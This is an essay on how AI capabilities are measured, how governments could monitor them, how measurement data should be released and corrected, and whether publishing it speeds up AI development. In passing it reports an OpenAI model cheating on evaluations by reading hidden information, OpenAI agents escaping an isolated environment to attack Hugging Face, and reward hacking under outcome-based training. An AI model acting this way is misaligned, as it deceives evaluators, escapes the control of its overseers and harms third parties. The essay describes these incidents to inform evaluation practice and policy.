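In all these cases, governments or citizens used measurements that someone else had chosen to make. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should do much more of the measuring themselves. They observed that governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but mostly dealt with AI by calling in experts when a problem arose, which was too slow.

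Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track two things. The first was the behaviour and effects of systems already in use, including bias and robustness. Their model was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit, and they wanted such one-off audits to become continuous. *Gender Shades* found that commercial facial-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and it led IBM to update its product. The US standards agency NIST later tested more than a hundred facial-recognition systems. *Gender Shades* had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so NIST's public measurement work helped people the agency had not planned for.

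Governments would also track research progress by following benchmark results, counting papers by field and country, and estimating from published papers how much compute each advance had needed. Where no good measure existed, as in robotics, they could run competitions to create one.

A government could use this information to check whether products obey the law, publish rankings that reward safer ones, set standards for impact assessments, compare its research base with other countries', direct funding to neglected problems, and spot new risks early. For example, officials who noticed a surge of research on AI for hacking could put more money into cyberdefence before criminals had the tools. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilots tied to a specific policy need, because a measurement office that nobody in government listened to would achieve little.

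Parts of the proposal now exist. The UK has its AI Security Institute, the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the OECD monitors reports of harm from AI. Governments have made less progress on keeping the core datasets in-house, which Whittlestone and Clark also wanted. The EU study of compute thresholds, for example, relied on Epoch AI's data. The Joint Research Centre had its own staff but also brought in 15 outside experts for less than a year, which resembles the temporary panels that Whittlestone and Clark hoped to replace.

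They also predicted that if governments did not act, the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, and companies would most likely pay for measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 and Anthropic's unreleased models both fit the first prediction. The second has happened less than they feared, since Epoch AI and METR get most of their money from other sources.

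Under the proposal, governments would look only at what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek access to companies' internal information, except for national security. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021. A government that followed the plan perfectly would still have missed Models 2, 3 and 4.

### Reporting to governments in private

One remedy is for developers to give governments information that they withhold from the public. Mulani and Whittlestone describe such a scheme in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, after the release of GPT-4. Companies would voluntarily send the government a "training run report" on each of their most powerful models. It would list every evaluation and its results, the training compute, and the number, type and location of the chips. Companies would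 update the report as work progressed, ideally sending versions at least a month before training began and a month before release.

The best argument for this arrangement is that companies may be more candid. A developer can tell a government that its model is good at hacking without alerting hackers, and can disclose its chip numbers without helping rivals plan their budgets. Mulani and Whittlestone noted that heads of AI companies had already said they were willing to share sensitive details with policymakers. The government would learn about a model before it was built, which no public benchmark allows, and would see the results of tests it could not run itself.

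Mulani and Whittlestone acknowledged that reports might leak, so only a few trusted officials would see the full versions. They also acknowledged that companies might avoid tests that could produce bad news if they had to report the results. To prevent this, they suggested assurances about how the government could use the information, and perhaps some protection from liability. These assurances could encourage testing, but could also stop the government from acting on what it learned.

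A more basic weakness is that hardly anyone could catch a mistake. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of three: a policy manager and two subject experts. Outside organisations would comment on the team's recommendations, but they would not see the evidence behind them. Even specialists are struggling to keep up. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it cannot hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

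METR's work at Anthropic shows why a second reader matters. In a statement published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. A government team reading similar evidence in private would face the same ambiguity, and the public might never learn about it.

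A private channel also depends on who is in government. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A published dataset would have remained available after the change of president.

Private reporting is most useful for details that would help an attacker or a rival, and it works better when there are also public measurements. An official who receives a company's compute figure can compare it with the model's public benchmark scores. Without those scores, the official would have to rely mostly on the company's word.

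### Would anyone act on bad news?

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Replying to a 2023 survey about funding better capability tests, he said there was a good chance they would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. Even accurate tests might not help, he added, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when AI became dangerous. He expected developers either to carry on, perhaps training their systems until the warning signs disappeared, or to realise the danger and slow down drastically. He would rather people worked on hard limits to AI capabilities straight away. His doubts about testing apply to public and private measurement alike.

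His worry about the tests has some support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Business Standard reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it doesn't create false security about capability, but a score may not measure what its readers think. METR's best-known result of 2026, however, alarmed people, and thezvi writes that it led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner.

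His doubt about a plan is harder to answer. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, and there were other hacking incidents. These attacks prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR published its measurement of Anthropic's acceleration only after Amodei's call. Anthropic also finished training Model 4 in September or October, around the time of the call. This broke no promise, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down together, but it does show that a shared sense of danger changes little without an agreement.

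The EU has something closer to a plan. Under its guidelines, the Commission would use fines to enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test and secure them, reduce risks, and report, but the rules do not set a capability level at which a developer must stop.

So far, events have supported Soares's concern that nobody has a plan for acting on the results more than his concern that testing creates false security. He also thought that some visibility into capabilities was probably necessary, and that tests could help people set limits and check that developers obeyed them. His objection is a good reason for governments and companies to decide in advance how they will respond to a given result, but a much weaker reason to keep results secret, because nobody can enforce a limit on capability without measuring it.

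## How to release measurement data so that others can use and correct them

A regulator who finds a model's training compute in a public database needs to know what the figure includes, where it came from and how wrong it might be. Without that information, the regulator can only trust the figure or ignore it. Good documentation also helps people find mistakes, and several of the best-known measurements in AI have contained serious errors.

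A producer may have good reasons to withhold some data even when nobody could use them to cause harm. Test questions lose their value once models have trained on them, and a source may stop publishing if someone draws attention to it.

### What a good release contains

Epoch AI's database of AI models, which now has more than 3,700 entries, illustrates most of the steps. The first step is to decide what belongs in the dataset. Epoch AI includes a model only if reliable documents show that it exists, it learns from data, and someone trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any of several further criteria, such as more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, or the best result so far on a recognised benchmark.

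The documentation applies these rules to some awkward cases. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first learning machines, counts even though it has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed and was historically important. A theoretical work on similar machines does not count, because it reports no trained model.

Inclusion rules also help users see what they can't conclude from the data. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and about 3,300 from later years. The staff had taken the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews, so a chart of models per year would partly reflect how hard they had searched for models from each period.

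The rules need to be the same everywhere they appear. The documentation for Epoch AI's database requires more than 5,000 citations, but the page that presents the database still gives the threshold as 1,000. One page defines a frontier model as one in the top 10 by training compute at release, and another as one in the top 5. A researcher who read only one of these pages could easily misdescribe their sample.

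Each column needs a definition precise enough that two people would fill it in the same way. Epoch AI defines training time as elapsed time, so ten chips running for one hour count as one hour. If its staff know only the year a model came out, they enter 1 July, and a user who missed that rule might wonder why so many models share that date. The documentation also shows how complete each column is. About 64 percent of models have a parameter count, but only 38 percent have a figure for training compute.

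Users also need to see where each entry came from. Almost every model in the database has a link to a paper, announcement or news article, and many have notes explaining how the staff reached a figure. Another column lists the method used, because the staff sometimes infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores when the developer has disclosed very little. Epoch AI warns users to leave those estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the results would partly reflect the relationship assumed in making the estimates.

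The data are useful only if people can access them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) is licensed for reuse with credit and offers the whole database as a CSV file, which any spreadsheet program can open, along with a short program that loads it. The file changes daily, so anyone who wants others to be able to repeat an analysis should save the version they used, because the access date in the suggested citation is not enough to recover it.

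A version history helps with this problem. The Epoch AI changelog describes three updates between June 2024 and July 2025, mostly to definitions and presentation, but does not list changes to individual entries. METR keeps a better record for its time horizons. It dates every addition and correction and still shows results from its original set of tasks beside those from the current one.

Finally, users need a way to report errors. Epoch AI gives an email address for reporting mistakes and missing models. Email is easy to use, but a public list of reported errors would also show users which figures others have questioned.

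### Working through one entry

Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is one of the best-documented entries. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens.

Like the European Commission, Epoch AI counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which adds four. The estimate is therefore:

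training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

= 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The notes for this entry contain a second estimate, based on hardware. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours for this model. Each chip can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, and the staff assumed the chips reached 40 percent of that speed. Multiplying these figures gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations, about 8 percent below the first estimate.

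The two estimates agree closely partly because the hardware estimate assumes 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, which would put the hardware estimate between 5.8 × 10²³ and 9.7 × 10²³, so its staff prefer to count operations when they have enough information.

Every estimate needs an error range. Epoch AI uses three labels for its 90 percent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Llama 2-70B is labeled Confident, so its range runs from 2.8 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. This range is much wider than the gap between the two estimates because the label describes a broad category, not this model.

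Even such a wide range can be enough to place a model between two regulatory thresholds. Both ends lie above the European Commission's 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models and below the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. A Speculative estimate may be too uncertain for this. If a model's central estimate were 2 × 10²⁵, its range would run from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶, and nobody could say with confidence whether it exceeded the higher threshold. GPT-4's entry is Speculative because the staff had to rely on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

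### How METR corrected its time horizons

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models look more capable than they were. METR (2026) explains that the problem lay in the curve it fits to each model's results. The curve has two adjustable numbers, the time horizon *h* and a slope *β*. For a task that takes a human a time *t*, it gives:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

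The chance of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, whatever the slope. But METR's software penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly flatter than the data warranted. The strongest models fail few of the tasks in the set, so the data barely constrain the far end of their curves, and a flatter curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

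METR could make this correction by refitting the curves to results it already had. Refitting required each model's success rate on each task, the human time for the task, and the code that fits the curve. METR publishes its raw data and code, so outsiders can check the new figures or try a different curve, which they could not do with only a table of one time horizon per model.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which was often a factor of two in each direction. METR also used the task-level data to show how fragile the highest figures were. It altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it reached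 50 percent at a shorter task length.

Outsiders have used the same data to criticise the measure. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted the tasks that take a human between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025, and found only 14. It credited METR for publishing the information that made the count possible. It also pointed out that publishing the topic of each task could let a developer train a model on those topics, perhaps without meaning to, and raise the model's time horizon.

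In January 2026, METR released a larger task set. The total grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human at least eight hours grew from 14 to 31. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR (2026) also disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the human times for the rest. This disclosure lets readers see that the longest time horizons depend heavily on those estimates.

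### How outsiders corrected the Chinchilla results

The researchers who re-examined the Chinchilla scaling results had much less to work with. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They concluded that both should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and many other developers adopted the rule.

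Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods. The third fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI tried to repeat the third method. They didn't have the original table of runs, so they recovered data from a chart. They converted the published file into a format that stores each dot's position and colour as text. The position gave the model's size and training compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered about 240 of the 400 or more runs this way.

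The published formula fitted these points badly. It implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the rate at which model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

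They found two causes. The first was rounding. The paper gave one exponent as 0.28, but a comment in its arXiv source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, that rounding makes the last term of the formula about 13 percent too large. The second was that the fitting software had stopped too early, because the original team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. One of the lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published the first version of their analysis.

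After correction, the third method agreed with the other two, giving around 20 tokens per parameter. The result still supported the well-known rule, but with much more uncertainty than the original paper had reported. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

This correction depended partly on luck. The chart happened to be in a format that preserved each dot, and the authors had left the exact numbers in a comment. With a downloadable table of all the runs, Besiroglu and colleagues would have needed neither, and they would also have had the runs they could not recover.

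Besiroglu and colleagues released their own code, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* to investigate a different problem. The original Chinchilla paper listed the dimensions and parameter counts of 50 models. When Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, none of the 50 matched the listed counts, and the largest difference was 15.2 percent. They refitted the loss formula using three versions of the counts, and the 20-to-1 rule held each time.

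*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed to replicate their conclusions.

### Public tests leak

Tests are harder to release than results, because publishing a test lets people check it for errors but also lets developers train on it.

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects, each based on a real bug that a programmer has already fixed. The model has to write its own fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark to remove faulty ones.

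By February 2026, OpenAI no longer trusted SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a second team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these problems. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

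OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were difficult for a model, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If a model could not pass any of those legitimately, its score could not exceed about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The audit shows that the three models had trained on some of the test, but it does not estimate how much this raised their scores.

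Faulty tests therefore lowered the score while contamination raised it, and a reader could not tell which effect was larger. Still, anyone can inspect a public test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and Epoch's own evaluations use only the 484 problems it could confirm work on its computers.

### Private tests hide their errors

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. This makes contamination less likely, but it also means that few people can notice a wrong answer in the benchmark.

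In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Together, these made up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent.

A model that solves a problem correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so these errors could have made models look worse at mathematics than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, though part of that increase presumably came from correcting the errors.

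Epoch AI could make the corrections because it had the problems and answers and was willing to recheck them. Most outsiders could not have done so, since only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. They have to take the corrections largely on trust, though Epoch AI published the number of changes and kept the old version available.

OpenAI funded the benchmark and is the only outside organization with access to a subset of its problems. A developer with such access could learn which kinds of mathematics to train a model on, even without training it on the problems themselves. Epoch AI has disclosed OpenAI's access, but readers cannot tell from the disclosure how large an advantage it gives.

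Epoch AI could help readers check for contamination by publishing separate scores for the problems OpenAI could see and the rest, without revealing any questions. If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems it could see, while other companies' models did equally well on both sets, contamination would be a likely explanation.

### Combining public and private questions

METR made such a comparison with its tasks, about 15 percent of which are public. It recalculated each model's time horizon using only the private tasks. For most models, the 50 percent horizon changed by no more than 10 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

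Contamination could explain this difference, but METR doubted that it did. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks that ask the model to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such tasks in general. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The comparison can show that a score needs investigating, but it includes too few tasks to establish the cause.

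A producer that publishes questions can also make developers less likely to train on them by accident. OpenAI recommends putting the questions behind a password and including canary strings, which are distinctive text that developers can search for when they filter training data. Both measures rely on developers' cooperation.

Private questions need protection too, because an evaluator has to show them to the model, and the company running it could keep a copy. METR therefore requires hosts to retain no data. By 2026, OpenAI's cheating model and escaped agents had shown that evaluators also had to guard against the models themselves, so answers and scoring code need to be kept where the model cannot reach them.

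Evaluators should also check afterwards whether the model cheated. METR uses software and human reviewers to search the records of its test runs for signs that a model earned a score without doing the task properly. Several people then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

Another solution is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI has built a test from unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The questions can be public because no answers exist to leak when the test begins. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems.

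Epoch AI names the model and the date for each solution from its own attempts, and links to a computer-checkable proof and a full record of the attempt where these are public. At the end of October 2026, every model it had tested had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than the first solution, so none should have learned a solution in training. Each problem loses this advantage once someone publishes a solution to it. The test also cannot distinguish weaker models from one another, because they would all score zero.

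### Protecting the source of the data

A producer may also withhold details so that it can keep collecting data. Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) describes a dataset of large groups of chips that work together, many of them used to train or run AI models. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one on data centres, but the original is still available to download.

For clusters in China, Epoch AI hides the names, removes the links to sources and rounds the numbers to one significant figure. The information came from public sources, but it feared that identifying the clusters would lead their owners to remove that information. Epoch AI had seen reports that Chinese organisations were becoming less open after American think tanks drew attention to what they published.

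Hiding the names of computing clusters would not be enough to keep them anonymous. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer in the United States, for example, has 37,632 AI chips, and anyone who searched for that number could probably identify it. Rounding the number to "about 40,000" would make this harder, because many more clusters could fit that description.

Rounding to one significant figure can change a value by up to a third. A cluster with 15,000 chips appears as 20,000, and one with 14,900 appears as 10,000. The possible error is much smaller when the first digit is large.

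| Published number of chips | True number could be | Largest error, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 to just under 15,000 | 33 percent |
| 20,000 | 15,000 to just under 25,000 | 33 percent |
| 50,000 | 45,000 to just under 55,000 | 11 percent |
| 90,000 | 85,000 to just under 95,000 | 6 percent |

Rounding errors can grow when a user combines two columns, such as when dividing a cluster's computing speed by its power use to find its efficiency. If rounding raises the speed by a third and lowers the power by a third, the calculated efficiency is twice the true value. Rounding can also distort comparisons over time. A cluster that grew from 14,000 chips to 16,000 would seem to have doubled, while one that grew from 15,000 to 24,000 would seem not to have changed.

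Many of these errors would cancel out in a national total, unless a few very large clusters dominated it. Missing clusters are a bigger problem for such totals. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the computing performance of the world's clusters as of March 2025.

The lost sources hinder anyone checking an entry more than the rounding does. Only 286 of the 482 records have a source link, and Chinese clusters probably account for most of the rest. A reader who doubts a figure without a link cannot look up its source, though Epoch AI may give the full dataset to some trusted researchers who ask.

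## Judging whether publication would speed up AI development

Contaminated tests and lost sources are practical reasons to withhold data. Some people have a broader reason, which is the fear that publication would speed up AI development ("acceleration") and leave less time to make it safe.

Publication could speed up AI development in several ways. An investor who reads that AI agents can finish a day's work may put more money into the companies building them. A researcher who sees where models fail learns what to work on next. A developer that discovers it is behind may spend more to catch up, as OpenAI's rivals might after reading its pretraining figures.

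In early 2025, a critic of Epoch AI argued online that the organisation was telling investors AI was a huge economic opportunity and giving developers benchmarks to optimise for. The critic assumed that nobody yet knew how to control very advanced AI, and that faster progress therefore increased the risk of catastrophe. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, replied that some of its publications, including FrontierMath, plausibly sped up AI development. Epoch AI accepted this because it expected reliable evidence to improve other people's decisions. Sevilla added that he would personally favour slightly faster development, though he felt very nervous about that view.

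The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a related concern in December 2024. Many people in AI safety saw automated AI research as a major danger and responded by publishing evaluations of it and alerting developers. *You Better Mechanize*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ngo's remark that someone trying to speed up automated AI research would take very similar steps.

Another critic distinguished between a score and a test that developers can run repeatedly. A developer can learn from a score that its model is weak at, say, long programming tasks. With an automatically graded test, it can also try a hundred changes to the model and keep whichever ones help. This critic thought capability tests probably did more harm than good unless their makers kept them out of developers' hands. On that view, a producer could publish its results freely but keep the questions private, as some already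 do to prevent contamination.

### Secrecy by default

The most detailed arguments for withholding are about research ideas. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its work private. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* explains that results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

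MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It could not predict whether a successful theory of alignment would also make AI more powerful, and it gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but no faster to compute. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop software that recognises cats in photographs, though the theory alone cannot do this. MIRI would want to share a theory like interval arithmetic as widely as possible, but sharing one like probability theory might do harm, and it might take years to find out which kind it had. It therefore favoured caution and potentially very long delays before publication.

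It had also noticed that its researchers avoided ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

MIRI expected that withholding results would make it harder to recruit, raise funds and get outside feedback. Waiting longer to publish a result would also leave others less time to build on it and make it more likely that someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

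This argument applies less well to measurements. Researchers may be unable to foresee how a theory will be used, but a compute estimate describes a system that someone has already built, so its uses are easier to guess. The harms of secrecy still apply to measurements. For example, outsiders could not have corrected the Chinchilla results if DeepMind had kept them private.

Conjecture, an AI startup that works on alignment, published its own rules four years later. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups may know about a private one. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. The company kept the number of people who know a secret small because each additional person makes a leak more likely.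 If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent.

Conjecture gives five examples of information that staff should presume to be hazardous, all concerning ways to train models faster. Three are code, a new technique, and a theory that leads to one. For the other two, staff must not reveal that the company has used a published technique to train models faster, or even that it is interested in doing so. Neither disclosure adds information about the technique, but both are attention hazards because they show a competitor which of many published papers to take seriously.

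Neither organisation lists measurements among the things to withhold. But the same reasoning would cover a table of scores showing that one little-known published technique had doubled a model's performance. A producer who shared the worry could publish the score without naming the technique, although readers could not then check how the testers obtained it.

### Christiano's case for publishing

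In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for publishing more about language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools and take many steps towards a goal. He encouraged the evaluation team that later became METR, which he had helped to set up, to share its tests, its results and its observations about what agents did well and badly. He also supported sharing small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. He was speaking only for himself and did not claim that the argument was complete.

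Christiano thought much of the danger came from people underestimating AI. A developer that underestimates its model may not protect it properly against theft. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities. He guessed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

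He accepted that publication could also attract investment and help researchers direct their work better, but he thought these effects were small. People who built language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. Enthusiasts were already scaling up AI so fast that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, and one more enthusiast would add little. Progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which did not require understanding their weaknesses in detail.

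He also doubted that secrecy would keep useful ideas from spreading. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Finally, he argued that the speedup from earlier investment is partly offset by slower progress later, because making the easy improvements now leaves fewer for the future. Overall, he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

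That ratio leaves some room for error. If the true harm were double his estimate and the true benefit half, a ratio of 5 would fall to 1.25, and publishing would still be worthwhile. If the harm were triple his estimate and the benefit a third, a ratio of 5 would fall to about 0.6 and a ratio of 10 to about 1.1. Someone who thinks his estimates could be that far off has little reason to trust the conclusion.

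One commenter worried that developers would compete for the best result on the team's tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. A team member replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. Another commenter thought the team should be ready to reconsider its policy if an evaluation accidentally led to a large improvement in AI. A third feared that secrecy would backfire. The arrival of autonomous agents in 2023 had surprised many people in AI safety, although the researchers building them had been discussing them openly.

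Christiano's claim about who learns most from publication is more convincing for released models than for unreleased ones, because developers can try a rival's released models themselves. They can't try Anthropic's internal models, so they may have learned as much as the public did when METR stated that AI itself had caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Working through the payback

In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and Christiano worried that they might be spending only millions on turning those models into useful agents. If so, cheap improvements would go unmade until investors noticed, and developers could then make many of them at once, just as AI was becoming dangerous. According to the payback argument, making some of those improvements early would speed up AI at first but slow it down later, because fewer would be left to make.

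Suppose that publishing a result speeds up AI by one day now. Let *c* be the number of days that the world gets back later, and let *w* be the value of each of those later days, compared with a day now. The net effect, measured in days at today's value, is:

net effect = *c* × *w* − 1

Christiano guessed that *c* was 0.5. He guessed that *w* was about 2 because safety researchers would get more done in a day if they could study very powerful systems directly. Subtracting 1 for the day lost now gives a net effect of 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so with these values the acceleration does neither harm nor good.

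Small changes to either guess reverse the sign of the net effect. Christiano was sympathetic to values of *c* from 0 to 0.9, and he thought *w* could be well above 2. The table shows the net effect for several combinations of *c* and *w*.

| Days returned later (*c*) | Later day worth the same (*w* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*w* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*w* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
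| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If later days are worth twice as much, the result varies from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days across his range for *c*. The break-even point is *c* = 1/*w*, so someone who thinks later days are worth four times as much needs to get back only a quarter of a day.

The value of *c* could also be negative. Some people argue that early success attracts researchers and money, which speed up later work too. If gaining a day now led to gaining another half-day later, *c* would be −0.5, and with *w* at 2 the loss would be two days.

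Christiano doubted the momentum argument but accepted that *c* could be negative for some kinds of progress. He pointed out that *c* must average zero across all kinds, since speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. It should be positive in neglected areas, where investment can still expand easily, and negative in heavily funded ones. He thought *c* was positive for most software improvements and well below zero for computer hardware.

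Nobody has measured *c* or *w*, and putting guesses into a formula does not make them more reliable. The formula also does not produce his ratio of 5 to 10, because his central guesses imply no harm for the benefits to outweigh. He seems to have based the ratio on a less favourable case. Elsewhere in the same argument, he wrote that he expected further acceleration to be harmful on balance, though much less so than many people feared.

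### What happened to agents

Christiano had two separate reasons for publishing. He thought that understanding AI is valuable. He also thought that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, so accidentally helping people improve them would do little harm.

In 2023, AI agents worked in steps that people could read, and each step was roughly what a person would have approved of. Christiano thought such agents might become as useful as human workers before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

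One commenter disagreed, expecting developers to train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments and reward them for the outcome. The commenter thought this would make the agents among the hardest AI systems to check or control. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

Developers have since invested heavily in that kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and is adjusted to make whatever earned good grades more likely. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that AI developers pay startups to copy popular software such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can practise using it. One supplier, Fleet, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. Fortune (2026) reported in March that another,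 Deeptune, had raised $43 million to simulate the daily work of accountants, customer-support staff and others.

Serious cheating also appeared sooner than Christiano had expected. METR has already caught an OpenAI model cheating on evaluations, while no model in Epoch AI's office test met its standard for an employee. Although that test covered only one office, the two results suggest that reward hacking came before human-level usefulness.

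Christiano was right about some of the technology. He offered to bet that models would benefit more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and later commenters cited studies that supported him. But his claim that agents are unusually safe is much weaker now that developers train them on graded outcomes.

The money going into agents also weakens the payback argument. He guessed 0.5 for *c* on the assumption that agents were neglected, and by his own rule *c* should fall as investment grows. If *c* had fallen to 0.2 while *w* stayed at 2, a day of acceleration would mean a net loss of 0.6 days instead of zero.

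Christiano's other reason for publishing does not depend on agents being safe. The commenter who disputed his view of agents still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. His ratio of 5 to 10 also did not include any special advantage of agents. The case for publishing is therefore weaker, but an opponent would still have to show that the time lost outweighs the better public understanding.

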